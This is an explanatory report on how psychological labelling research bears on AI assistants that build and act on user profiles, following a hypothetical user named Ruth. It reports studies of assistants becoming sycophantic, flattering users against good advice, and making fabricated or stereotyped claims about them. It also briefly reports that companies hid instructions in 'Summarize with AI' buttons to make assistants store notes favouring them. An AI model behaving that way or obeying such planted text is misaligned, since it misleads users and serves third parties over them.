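The opponent then played the third man, who had been told nothing about him. By then the researchers had encouraged half of the opponents to think their choice of noise reflected the type of person they were, and the other half to think it reflected how the other player had treated them. In the first group, men with the hostile label now averaged 4.30 and men with the gentle label 2.70. In the second group, the label no longer made a reliable difference (3.35 against 3.77). Hostile treatment changed how a man behaved towards the person who treated him that way, but the change lasted into the next game only if he had been encouraged to attribute his behaviour to his own character.

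Each condition had only nine opponents, and Snyder and Swann did not check whether any of them had come to think of himself as hostile. Some may have simply decided that loud noise was a strategy that suited them. Even so, the result suggests that the wording of an assistant's advice could matter. An assistant that tells Ruth "You didn't trust the figures" attributes her dread to her situation, while one that says "since you find presentations stressful" attributes it to her character.

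People may also take up a description that someone states to them. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to stop fifth graders littering. One group repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy people, another heard that they should be, and a control group heard neither. Describing the children as tidy worked considerably better than urging them to be tidy. A second study tried a similar approach with mathematics. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the data, indicates that second graders who were repeatedly told they were good at maths improved more than the other groups between the first tests and the last, several weeks later.

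Both of these labels were compliments, and a child called tidy has a reputation to keep up. The experiment doesn't show whether children would come to fit the label "messy" as readily, or whether an adult would come to fit the label "socially anxious".

### Teachers' expectations

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which took place in 1965 at a Californian elementary school. The researchers told teachers that a new test had identified pupils who were about to spurt ahead intellectually, but they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. A year later the supposed spurters had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the other children 8.4. The advantage was 15.4 points in first grade and 9.5 in second, with no clear effect in any higher grade.

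Only 19 of the spurters were in those two grades. Critics also found some odd scores, such as a child who went from 17 to 110 and another who went from 113 to 211. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, notes that the difference between the groups disappears without five such cases. Rosenthal and Jacobson themselves reported in a footnote that a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools found no benefit in total IQ. In that repeat, boys benefited on the reasoning part of the test and girls did worse, the reverse of the original result.

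Many researchers tried to replicate the effect, and their disagreement turned out to be informative. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. But the result depended heavily on how long the teachers had known their pupils before the researchers misled them:

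| Contact before the false information | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 |
| One week | 3 | 0.26 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.04 |

Teachers who already knew a child apparently didn't believe the researchers. In one of the failed experiments, 61 per cent of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the children to improve. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to try harder to convince them, which may explain some of the pattern. Still, two weeks of ordinary contact seems to have been enough to protect pupils from a false label, because their teachers had better information.

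Outside experiments, most expectations have some basis. Jussim reports that, after researchers allow for pupils' earlier results and motivation, a pupil whose teacher expects one standard deviation more of her early in the year ends it about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. Teachers' expectations predict results much better than that, but he attributes two thirds to three quarters of their predictive power to accuracy and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy. Jussim and Harber reached the same general view in their 2005 literature review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*. John Hattie's *Visible Learning* (2009) gives a much higher average of 0.43 standard deviations, but that figure pools meta-analyses of quite different outcomes, so it is a poor guide to how much a false belief changes a pupil.

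A much larger study found an effect towards the low end. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used about 2.5 million records from North Carolina, where teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale before seeing the results of a state test. Pupils rated one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher, but this mostly reflects teachers' knowledge of their pupils. To isolate the effect of expectations, Hill and Jones worked out how optimistic each teacher was about similar pupils in other years, then compared the same pupil's scores under more and less optimistic teachers. One extra level of expectation raised the score by 0.067 standard deviations. As a check, they tested whether next year's teacher affected this year's score and found almost no effect.

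The difference between 0.84 and 0.067 is a reason for caution when judging a user model by how well it predicts. Hill and Jones's method also has a limit. It measures the benefit of having a teacher who is optimistic about pupils in general, and such a teacher may help a whole class. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant that treated all its users as capable, and the benefit of that would not be an effect of the user model. Experiments like Rosenthal and Jacobson's, in which some children in a class get the label and others don't, are closer to Ruth's case.

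#### Whether the effects build up

In *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, Jussim says classroom data clearly show that the small effects of teachers' expectations do not accumulate. He grants that the argument for accumulation sounds compelling: a pupil learns less because a teacher expects little, then the next year's teacher sees a weaker record and expects even less. Hill and Jones also found no trace of one year's expectations in the next year's scores.

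The one exception was pupils who kept the same teacher for a second year. The teacher's earlier expectation had roughly twice the usual effect on them. The estimate is imprecise because such pairings make up only about 3 per cent of the records, but it fits the idea that a new teacher gives a pupil a fresh start. Ruth, by contrast, may keep the same assistant and the same profile for years.

#### Who is most affected

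Although average effects are near 0.1, some are large. According to Jussim, some of the largest on record were among African-American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement. Effects are also stronger when teachers are rigid and slow to revise their opinions, and in first, second and seventh grade. Seventh grade was often the first year of junior high school, so he suggests that being somewhere new matters more than being young. Raudenbush had also noticed that the effects reappeared in seventh grade, and pointed out that when pupils move to a new school, their teachers know less about them too.

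Jussim thinks the best evidence suggests that high expectations do more good than low ones do harm, although many early researchers assumed the opposite. His view is mildly reassuring about labels like Ruth's.

### People who resist

In most of these experiments, the labelled person had little reason to object. The women on the headphones, for example, didn't know anyone had a picture of them. William Swann, who had worked with Snyder on the noise experiment, later studied what happens when a description contradicts what people firmly believe about themselves. His self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-concept makes the world more predictable, and that they will work to correct a mistaken impression.

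In an experiment that Swann and Craig Hill published in 1982, a partner told people who considered themselves dominant that they seemed submissive, and told people who considered themselves submissive that they seemed dominant. Those who had a chance to respond played up the trait they believed they had, and their view of themselves barely changed. The self-views of those who couldn't respond moved further towards the partner's description.

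Swann and Robin Ely tested the two processes against each other in 1984. Interviewers met women whom they wrongly expected to be extraverted or introverted. Some interviewers were confident of this expectation and others were not, and some women were surer than others of how outgoing they were. The surer women behaved in line with their own view, whatever the interviewer believed. A woman behaved as the interviewer expected only when the interviewer was confident and the woman was unsure.

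Self-verification does not always protect people from a label. Swann and his colleagues also found that people with a low opinion of themselves often prefer to be with someone who shares that opinion. If Ruth thinks she is a good speaker who had a bad spring, she will probably tell the assistant that it has misread her. But if she has thought of herself as shy since childhood, she may be relieved to be called "socially anxious" and like the assistant better for noticing. She would then have little reason to correct the entry, which could entrench a belief she already held.

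### When a label takes hold

A label has to be believable to have much effect. Snyder and Swann point out that this condition is easy to meet, since most people think they have a wide variety of traits and readily accept bogus descriptions of their personality. An assistant should meet it easily, since it builds its description from what the user has told it.

A label's authority matters both to whoever acts on it and to the person it describes. Jussim notes that diagnostic labels such as ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) strongly shape what teachers expect, presumably because they seem scientific, even though large minorities of pupils have the wrong label. A teacher can at least come to doubt a label after two weeks with the child, but the assistant has little except Ruth's own remarks to check its entry against. It is much less obvious that the person described would give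 an assistant the authority of a psychiatrist, or even a teacher.

An assistant may often be talking to people who are already unsure of themselves, though it has no special power to make them so. Someone starting a new job or getting over a divorce has a lot to ask, and is somewhat like a seventh grader in a new school. A user who is twenty years into a career and asks only for help with spreadsheets is unlikely to be changed by the assistant's expectations.

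An assistant's clearest advantage over people is probably repetition. The children in Miller and colleagues' study were told repeatedly that they were tidy, but a busy teacher may forget to say it. An assistant that consults a stored entry describing a user as anxious can give advice suited to an anxious person every working day, and, unlike a teacher, it isn't replaced at the end of the school year.

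The assistant usually can't keep other people away from Ruth, so her colleagues' expectations compete with the assistant's, much as a new teacher's compete with the old one's. The label is more likely to shape a user who lives alone, works from home and talks over most decisions with the assistant first. It is also more likely to shape Ruth on subjects she discusses with nobody else, and a person who is embarrassed about dreading presentations may well keep that from her colleagues.

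## How an AI assistant models its user and acts on the model

Ruth may tell only her assistant that she dreads presentations. This can affect the advice she gets later only if the assistant draws a conclusion from her remarks, stores it, retrieves it when it is relevant and changes its answer because of it. OpenAI has rebuilt parts of this process twice since 2024, so a study of ChatGPT's memory may describe a system that most users no longer have.

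### From a remark to a stored description

An assistant can start making inferences about its user within a single chat, without any memory feature. A language model bases each reply on the text of the conversation so far, known as its context. If Ruth says in her first message that the committee chair talked over her, that remark can still shape the tenth reply. A new chat starts with an empty context, so the remark won't affect replies there unless something carries it over.

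OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to do this in April 2024, with a list of saved memories. During a conversation, the model could call a tool to store a sentence about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how this memory has changed, compares the early version to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who had flown home.

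OpenAI's remedy, which it calls dreaming, is a background process that reads many past conversations and writes a summary of the user. From April 2025, a first version supplemented the saved memories. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 can work without them, and it revises the summary as time passes, for instance by rewriting a planned trip as a past one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, says that memory can also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the country.

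Under the older system, the model had to decide during a single conversation that Ruth was socially anxious and save that description. A background process can combine her remarks from March and April, even if neither would have justified an entry alone. It can also drop the description later, but an entry about a trait is harder to update than one about a trip, because a trait has no known end date.

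OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company's scores between 2025 and 2026 rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent for recall, from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent for following preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent for accuracy over time. These improvements help a vegetarian who wants recipes. But if the summary contains "prefers written reports", an assistant that offers Ruth a memo counts as following her preferences, whether or not she ever preferred memos.

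Other companies also draw on information from outside the chat. Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and Meta's assistant uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. An assistant could therefore have a description of someone who has never told it anything personal.

A developer could also train a model on one person's data. In 2024 Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues proposed training a small set of extra weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, on each user's history while leaving the shared model unchanged. A user model stored in weights has no entries to read or correct. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers trained models on individuals' social media posts, and many participants found the result creepy. OpenAI may train its shared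 models on people's chats if they leave a setting on, but that changes the assistant for all users rather than creating a model of Ruth.

### From the description to the answer

When users share a model, software has to add a description of the user asking the question to the model's context, alongside the question. The simplest method is to add the user's whole profile every time. When there is too much stored material to include, the software searches it for parts relevant to the question.

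Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a system that does both. It adds a profile of ten attributes to the question, including age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences. A separate step decides whether the question also calls for past conversations. If it does, the software converts the question and each stored passage into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores each passage h against the question q:

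- similarity(q, h) = (q · h) / (|q| |h|)

The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The software puts the three highest-scoring passages before the question, and the model receives all of this text as input when it answers.

In June, Ruth asks about an invitation to speak. A search by topic would probably find the budget presentation and the committee meeting, because both are about speaking to a group. It could easily miss a workshop that she ran well in May and mentioned only while asking about room bookings. The assistant would then remind her of her two worst experiences just when she was deciding whether to speak.

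Jain and colleagues point out that companies reveal little about how their products choose and insert such material. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve a response, and that it may also use memory to word a web search. A profile can therefore influence which pages the assistant reads before it responds. If Ruth asks what to do about the conference, the assistant might search for advice on posters and never find the page about five-minute talks for beginners.

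### What the model represents without writing it down

A language model can infer things about a user even when that user's profile is empty. As it processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to attributes of the user. Researchers can read these patterns with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations.

Yida Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with an open model from Meta, Llama 2. They generated conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, ran them through the model and recorded its activations. For each attribute they then fitted a formula of roughly this form:

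- p = σ( w · x + b )

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for social anxiety, a researcher would collect conversations from people known to be anxious or at ease, and adjust w and b until p was high for the anxious people and low for the others. Given Ruth's conversation, the probe might return 0.8.

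An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model might not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the activations by adding a multiple of a probe's weights (x′ = x + αw), without changing the conversation. The model's answers shifted to suit the kind of user that the altered activations represented, so the representation does affect what the model writes.

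*Reading Between the Prompts*, a 2025 paper by Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues, applied similar methods to conversations containing stereotyped hints about the user. Models inferred the user's demographic group from the hints, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user explicitly claimed a different identity. Using a probe to push the activations towards the stated identity reduced the problem. If the same is true of personality, Ruth could write "I'm actually fine in front of groups", get a polite acknowledgement, and still receive advice for a nervous person. Nobody seems to have tested that, and outsiders can't run probes on ChatGPT because they have no access to its activations.

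A saved entry carries over from one chat to the next, but the model builds this internal representation afresh each time from the text it receives, which may include Ruth's profile. Deleting "socially anxious" would remove one source of the impression but leave any others, such as the apologetic wording of her requests.

### What profiles contain, and how often they go too far

The best evidence about real profiles comes from Dash and colleagues, who analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people in Europe and the United States. The participants had requested their data under European data protection law and then donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. These memories came from the older list, so they provide little evidence about the summaries that dreaming produces.

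Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. The search could have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share may be somewhat lower. But even if it missed several times as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have created most of the entries unasked.

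They also found psychological information in 52 per cent of entries, though most of it was not very intimate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, intentions, beliefs and desires. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14 per cent. Only about one in fourteen of all entries therefore recorded a feeling, such as loneliness despite having friends and family. The 52 per cent figure does not show how many entries resemble Ruth's.

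About 35 per cent of participants had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI says on a help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, that it trains ChatGPT not to remember such details unless the user asks. The 35 per cent figure relies on GPT-4o's labels, which matched human annotators' labels only 74 per cent of the time for this kind of data.

Most entries were faithful to what people had typed. When GPT-4o compared them with each user's history, it rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that weren't included in the material GPT-4o checked. A typical weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That inference goes less far beyond the evidence than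 inferring social anxiety from two dreaded presentations.

A much higher error rate comes from Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*. They invented 150 people and gave 12 models three facts about each, for example that the user was a software engineer, had been rock climbing and owned a cat that knocked over the coffee. The models then had to carry out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into four categories:

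- Grounded claims restated something the user had said.
- Reasonable claims went one common-sense step further.
- Stereotyped claims relied on what people of that age, sex or occupation are supposed to be like.
- Fabricated claims had no basis in the three facts.

On average, 42 per cent of a model's claims fell into the last two categories, and no model's share was below 35 per cent. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim went too far.

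Much of the difference between 42 per cent and the 9 per cent or so of weak and unsupported entries in real profiles comes from the tasks. Dash and colleagues examined notes, whereas Sun and colleagues examined writing that often required invention. When the models had to describe a home they had been told nothing about, 58 per cent of their claims went beyond the evidence. The figure was 27 per cent for the birthday present task, which required less invention because a climber can be given climbing equipment. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models only to list what they could infer, with evidence, Claude rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the inferences.

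So models that are fairly careful when inferring things about a user become careless when they have to sound convincing. This matters mainly if the convincing text ends up in the user's profile. Suppose Ruth asks for a short biography for her department's website, and the assistant calls her "a quiet presence who prefers to work behind the scenes". If she leaves the line in, a later summary of her chats might record it as fact.

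Sun and colleagues ran a pilot on this kind of build-up. Over eight rounds of conversation, the number of attributes GPT-5.5 inferred per user rose from about 18 to 125. The model kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. But the pilot had only two invented users, and the models were instructed to retain what they had stored, so it can't show how quickly errors accumulate in a product designed to revise its summaries.

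Errors can also come from third parties. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one could make a user's assistant store a note to trust that company or recommend its products first.

### What a profile does to the answer

Jain and colleagues tested whether knowing a user makes an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only cases in which the forum had decided that the person had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that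 the person had done anything wrong.

Each model answered without context, with a student's full two weeks of chats, and with a memory profile the researchers distilled from those chats. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Two weeks of chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
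| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than the information in it. Two other results support this. Some models became more agreeable even when their context held only unrelated conversations, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points. And agreement did not depend on how well the model had understood the student's personality. An assistant might therefore also become more agreeable towards Ruth if her profile read "at ease in front of groups", because the effect would come from having a profile at all, whatever its contents.

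For political explanations, the content of the user model did matter. Students rated how closely a model's account of topics such as immigration matched their own views. Giving the model their chats made no difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly guessed their politics.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on content in a direct test. When they reversed the preference recorded in a profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, 94.8 per cent of the answers switched sides. This is the first half of the experiment described at the start. It shows that the answer depends on the profile, but not that a reader would be persuaded by it.

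Their wider study covered 13 models and compared their answers without user context to their answers with both a profile and retrieved memories. With the added context, average scores on three measures fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points on scales from 0 to 100. The study reports these declines as percentages, but they are not shares of answers that went wrong.

A model scored each answer on how well it avoided irrelevant personalization, meaning mentions of the user's attributes where the answer didn't need them. The average score fell by 45.9 points, from 100 to about 54. The tested models sometimes answered a factual question with personal advice, and their accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge fell by up to 4.3 per cent.

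Preference narrowing, where the fall was 41.7 points, is closer to what happens to Ruth. Wang and colleagues gave the models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled the options that came up for each request, about 20 on average, and used a model to mark which would be useful to each person. The answers included about 81 per cent of the useful options when the models had no user context, and about 40 per cent when they had a profile and memories. The missing options varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health.

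These answers left out options that the researchers' own procedure had marked as useful for that person, which is a problem even though a short, well-chosen list can be better than a long one. Human annotators agreed with the marking 84 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is less certain, because a separate statistical analysis of 800 responses in the same paper found that the profile shifted this measure by only about 5 or 6 points.

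The average score on the sycophancy measure fell from 87 to 25. The judging model compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it had drifted towards the user's preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 21, so GPT-5.1's steadiness in the earlier study isn't enough to conclude that the company had solved the problem. People want some of this drift from personalization, but it is a fault when someone asks for a neutral assessment and gets their own opinion back.

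A profile can also change how a model understands the user's situation. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models standard tests of emotional understanding, in which the right answer doesn't depend on who the user is. The models interpreted identical scenarios differently when the profile changed, for instance from a single mother with two jobs to a wealthy executive. Several of the stronger models were more accurate for people with advantaged profiles. Similarly, an assistant's profile of Ruth might lead it to interpret her irritation with a colleague as nerves.

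Most of these experiments looked at single answers, but a profile could matter more or less over a long exchange. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 166 people debate a controversial question with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against each person's view. Half of the chatbots also received the person's background, a one-sentence self-description and their opinion on the topic. After the debate, the researchers had each chatbot rate its position on a five-point scale. Chatbots without a profile had moved by 1.20 points and those with one by 1.46, mostly towards the user, while people's own opinions barely changed.

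Most of that movement happened without any profile, and the extra quarter of a point could be chance, given how much the scores varied. What people typed during the debate was apparently enough to move the chatbot toward their view. Users also underestimated how far the chatbot had moved. If Ruth argues that the conference isn't worth her time, the assistant may come to agree for reasons that have little to do with her profile, and she may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

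### Four routes to the user

When an assistant changes its answer to Ruth based on its model of her, it may name a trait, imply it, select which options she sees, or treat her differently. These often occur together, but they differ in what she can notice and in which of the psychological effects described earlier they could cause.

An assistant names a trait when it writes "since you're socially anxious, a poster might suit you better". Ruth could also read the description on her memory page. Some products offer such descriptions as entertainment. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, for example, was an optional review that showed users the themes of their 2025 conversations. Naming is the route closest to telling schoolchildren that they are tidy. It is also the easiest to resist, because Ruth can see the claim and tell the assistant it's wrong.

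If the assistant instead opens its reply with "It's completely fine to say no to this", it has implied the trait, because people rarely write that to someone who enjoys speaking. Ruth might work out what the assistant thinks of her, or just absorb the idea that the invitation is something to fear. A study that counted only explicit mentions of a user's attributes would miss this.

An assistant can act on its model of Ruth by selecting what to suggest, without describing her in the answer. When she asks how to take part in the conference, it suggests posters, written summaries and online discussion boards, but leaves out the panel with three other planners, which she might have enjoyed. OpenAI's demonstration of its new memory shows the same kind of selection, though more openly. When asked to plan a few free days in Singapore at the end of a work trip, ChatGPT without memory sends the traveller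 to a large food market on the first evening. With memory, it recommends restaurants that take reservations and explains that the user dislikes cramped seating. Without that explanation, the traveller could have discovered the missing market only by comparing answers with somebody else.

Finally, the assistant can offer Ruth the same options as everyone else but treat her differently once she has chosen. Suppose she accepts the invitation after all and asks for comments on her draft. The assistant would tell a user whose profile reads "confident speaker" that the opening is dull and the third slide makes no sense, but it tells Ruth, whom it has profiled as anxious, that she has done really well and should remember to breathe. She is grateful, but she gives a worse talk than she could have. This route most resembles a teacher's low expectations, and the findings on sycophancy and emotional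 interpretation make it plausible, although neither study compared the feedback that anxious and confident users get on the same work.

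## How people respond when a machine describes or assesses them

When an assistant tells Ruth that she is socially anxious, or implies it in its advice, she may accept the description, reject it as wrong, or start presenting herself in whatever way she thinks the system favours. Most experiments on these reactions have used adverts, sensors and hiring software rather than assistants with memories. They are still useful because participants believed that a machine had drawn a conclusion about them or was about to.

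### Adverts that work as labels

Many websites choose adverts by behavioural targeting, which uses a person's searches, clicks and purchases to guess what they will buy. Someone shown an advert for hiking boots this way may conclude that a company considers her outdoorsy. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested whether people then come to see themselves that way too.

In the first of their four studies, 188 students spent ten minutes planning a trip online, and browsed other websites if they finished early. Everyone then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". One group read that the advert reflected their online activity, another that it reflected their age and gender, and a control group read no explanation. The advert didn't depend on anything the students had done, so the groups differed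 only in why they believed they were seeing it.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students who thought an advert was based on their browsing were more likely than the others to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also keener on a discount voucher for the restaurant. Marsden's *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* gives their average purchase intention as 4.18, compared with 3.39 for students targeted by age and gender and 3.56 for the control group. The last two did not differ reliably, so knowing that a company had targeted them wasn't enough to make students more interested in buying. An advert based on a person's own browsing seems to describe her as an individual, whereas one aimed at young women describes them only in general.

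The next two studies asked people how they saw themselves. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes an advert for a luxury watch. People who thought the advert was based on their browsing history rated themselves as more sophisticated than people who thought it was untargeted. The third study used an advert for an environmentally friendly speaker, and people who thought it was based on their browsing saw themselves as greener. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that these people also became more interested in giving money to an environmental charity. The charity result is more telling because a person might want the speaker just because she trusts a recommendation based on her tastes, but that trust wouldn't make her want to donate. Lacasse (2016) mentions a similar result for labels given by humans. People who were called ecologically conscious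 after a green purchase went on to choose other green products.

The fourth study found a limit to the effect. The researchers advertised hot chocolate as a drink for either the outdoors or the indoors, and the outdoor version did nothing to people who had no interest in outdoor activities. But an advert that correctly treated someone as not outdoorsy could make them feel even less so. This suggests that an implied label mostly strengthens a leaning the person already has, in either direction. If so, user models should tend to move people with different profiles further apart. In Ruth's case, the entry "loves rock climbing" would probably have no effect, but "socially anxious" could, because she did dread two presentations.

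Marsden prefers a simpler explanation, priming, in which a reminder brings related thoughts to mind. The note about online activity may have reminded students of things they had done, and those memories may have made them feel sophisticated even if they didn't think anyone had labelled them. Every group saw the wording of the advert, so that can't have been the prime. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by reminding people of their browsing without suggesting that a company had drawn conclusions from it.

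#### An unflattering advert

Nearly everybody would like to be sophisticated or green, but the labels that worry people about user models are less pleasant. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), a master's thesis that comes close to a replication, tested an insulting label. The 120 participants, all students, sent in their Instagram data, supposedly to train a new advertising system. The researchers deleted the data at once. Most of the students then saw an advert for fitness classes with one of two captions. One was written for someone who exercised regularly, and the other read "Put the chips down and get off the couch". Half of these students read that the system had matched the advert to their data, and the other half read that the system had failed to do so and had chosen the advert at random.

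Everyone then rated their own appearance on a scale from 1 to 4. With the insulting caption, students who thought the advert was personalized gave themselves an average of 2.01, compared with 2.62 for those who thought it was random. With the friendly caption, the two averages were almost the same, 2.37 and 2.30.

A gap of 0.61, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, is large for one advert. But students who saw no advert averaged 2.35, and neither group that saw the insulting advert differed reliably from them. The label may have lowered one group's opinion of themselves, or the other group may have felt better on learning that a rude advert had nothing to do with them. Students who read that the insulting advert was personalized also did not rate it as any more personalized than the others did, so it isn't clear that they believed this. And each group had only about two dozen people. The thesis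 therefore gives some reason to think that an unwelcome label can do harm, but it neither confirms nor overturns the 2016 result.

Petro also tested the proposed explanation that targeted adverts make people feel watched, and that people then adjust their self-image to suit the watcher. Feeling more publicly identifiable did not predict how students rated their appearance. Nor did the students feel more observed by the advertising system than by advertisers, the researchers or their own followers.

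### Machine readings of feelings and prospects

People can usually say whether they enjoy hiking, but they are less sure what they are feeling at a given moment, so a machine can influence them more easily. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, ran an experiment with 64 people using electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical conductance that come with sweating. It rises with both excitement and dread, so it can't distinguish between them. The researchers presented the signal to participants as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation.

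The system's interpretation significantly affected what people said they were feeling. Participants described ways of testing its output but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system could detect something about their emotions that they could not. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such devices to measure emotions objectively.

Here the machine did measure something real, and only the label was arbitrary. A chat assistant has no sensor and works from what Ruth types. If it tells her on the morning of a talk that she seems nervous, she has less reason to believe it than the participants had to believe the device, though she may not consider that. Emotions are also easier to change than traits, so calling her racing heart "nerves" could spoil that morning without changing how she describes herself a year later.

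A recommendation can also imply a description of the person who receives it. French (2018) found that algorithmic recommendations influenced how people saw themselves, and that the size of the effect depended on how they understood the system. In the study, as Petro describes it, women received career recommendations supposedly based on their Facebook history. Their self-image changed most when they thought the recommendation reflected something about them rather than about the system. Those who used Facebook more actively or considered the system objective were more likely to think this. Heavy users of an assistant are likely to have both characteristics, since they have told it a lot and presumably trust it.

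### The Barnum effect

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them the same report, presented as an individual assessment. It described the reader, for example, as sometimes sociable and at other times reserved. On average, the students rated its accuracy above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this tendency to accept vague descriptions as personally accurate the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

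The Barnum effect probably contributes to some of the results so far, but it doesn't fully explain them. "Sophisticated" is flattering and loosely defined, so the students may have agreed to it without changing their minds. People also accept a vague description more readily when they think someone prepared it for them, as the note about browsing implied. But in the 2016 studies everyone saw the same advert, and people's self-ratings differed according to why they thought they were seeing it. A general readiness to accept compliments would have raised all the groups' ratings equally, and it wouldn't explain why people with no interest in the outdoors were unaffected.

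The Forer effect is a particular problem for studies that ask users how accurate a profile is. *Navigating AI Fallibility* (Wang, Anyi and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which most people called machine-written personality profiles "creepily accurate". Forer's students also rated their profiles as accurate, though he had given them all the same one. If Ruth reads on her memory page that she is thoughtful, values clarity and can be hard on herself, we learn almost nothing about the system from her approval. A fairer test would show her two profiles, her own and a stranger's, and ask which is hers. She would recognise "works in a city planning office" at once, but might hesitate over "socially anxious", since most people can remember dreading something.

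How accurately people judge whether a description fits them is also a separate question from whether it changes them. For example, a person can accept a horoscope and forget it within hours.

### Performing for an AI judge

People may also change their behaviour before a system has said anything about them, because they have ideas about which traits it favours. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them, a tendency named the AI assessment effect. The evidence comes from 12 studies and a survey of job applicants, with 13,342 participants altogether. The 1,421 applicants surveyed had taken a company's game-based test, and those who suspected more strongly that an algorithm was judging them reported adapting their behaviour slightly more.

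In one of the studies, 513 people imagined applying to a college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in a field test on Upwork, a website for freelancers, where Goergen and colleagues advertised for someone to plan a real event. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, applicants who expected an AI to read their applications rated themselves 4.41, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a recruiter. However, the researchers could not fully randomize who saw which advert.

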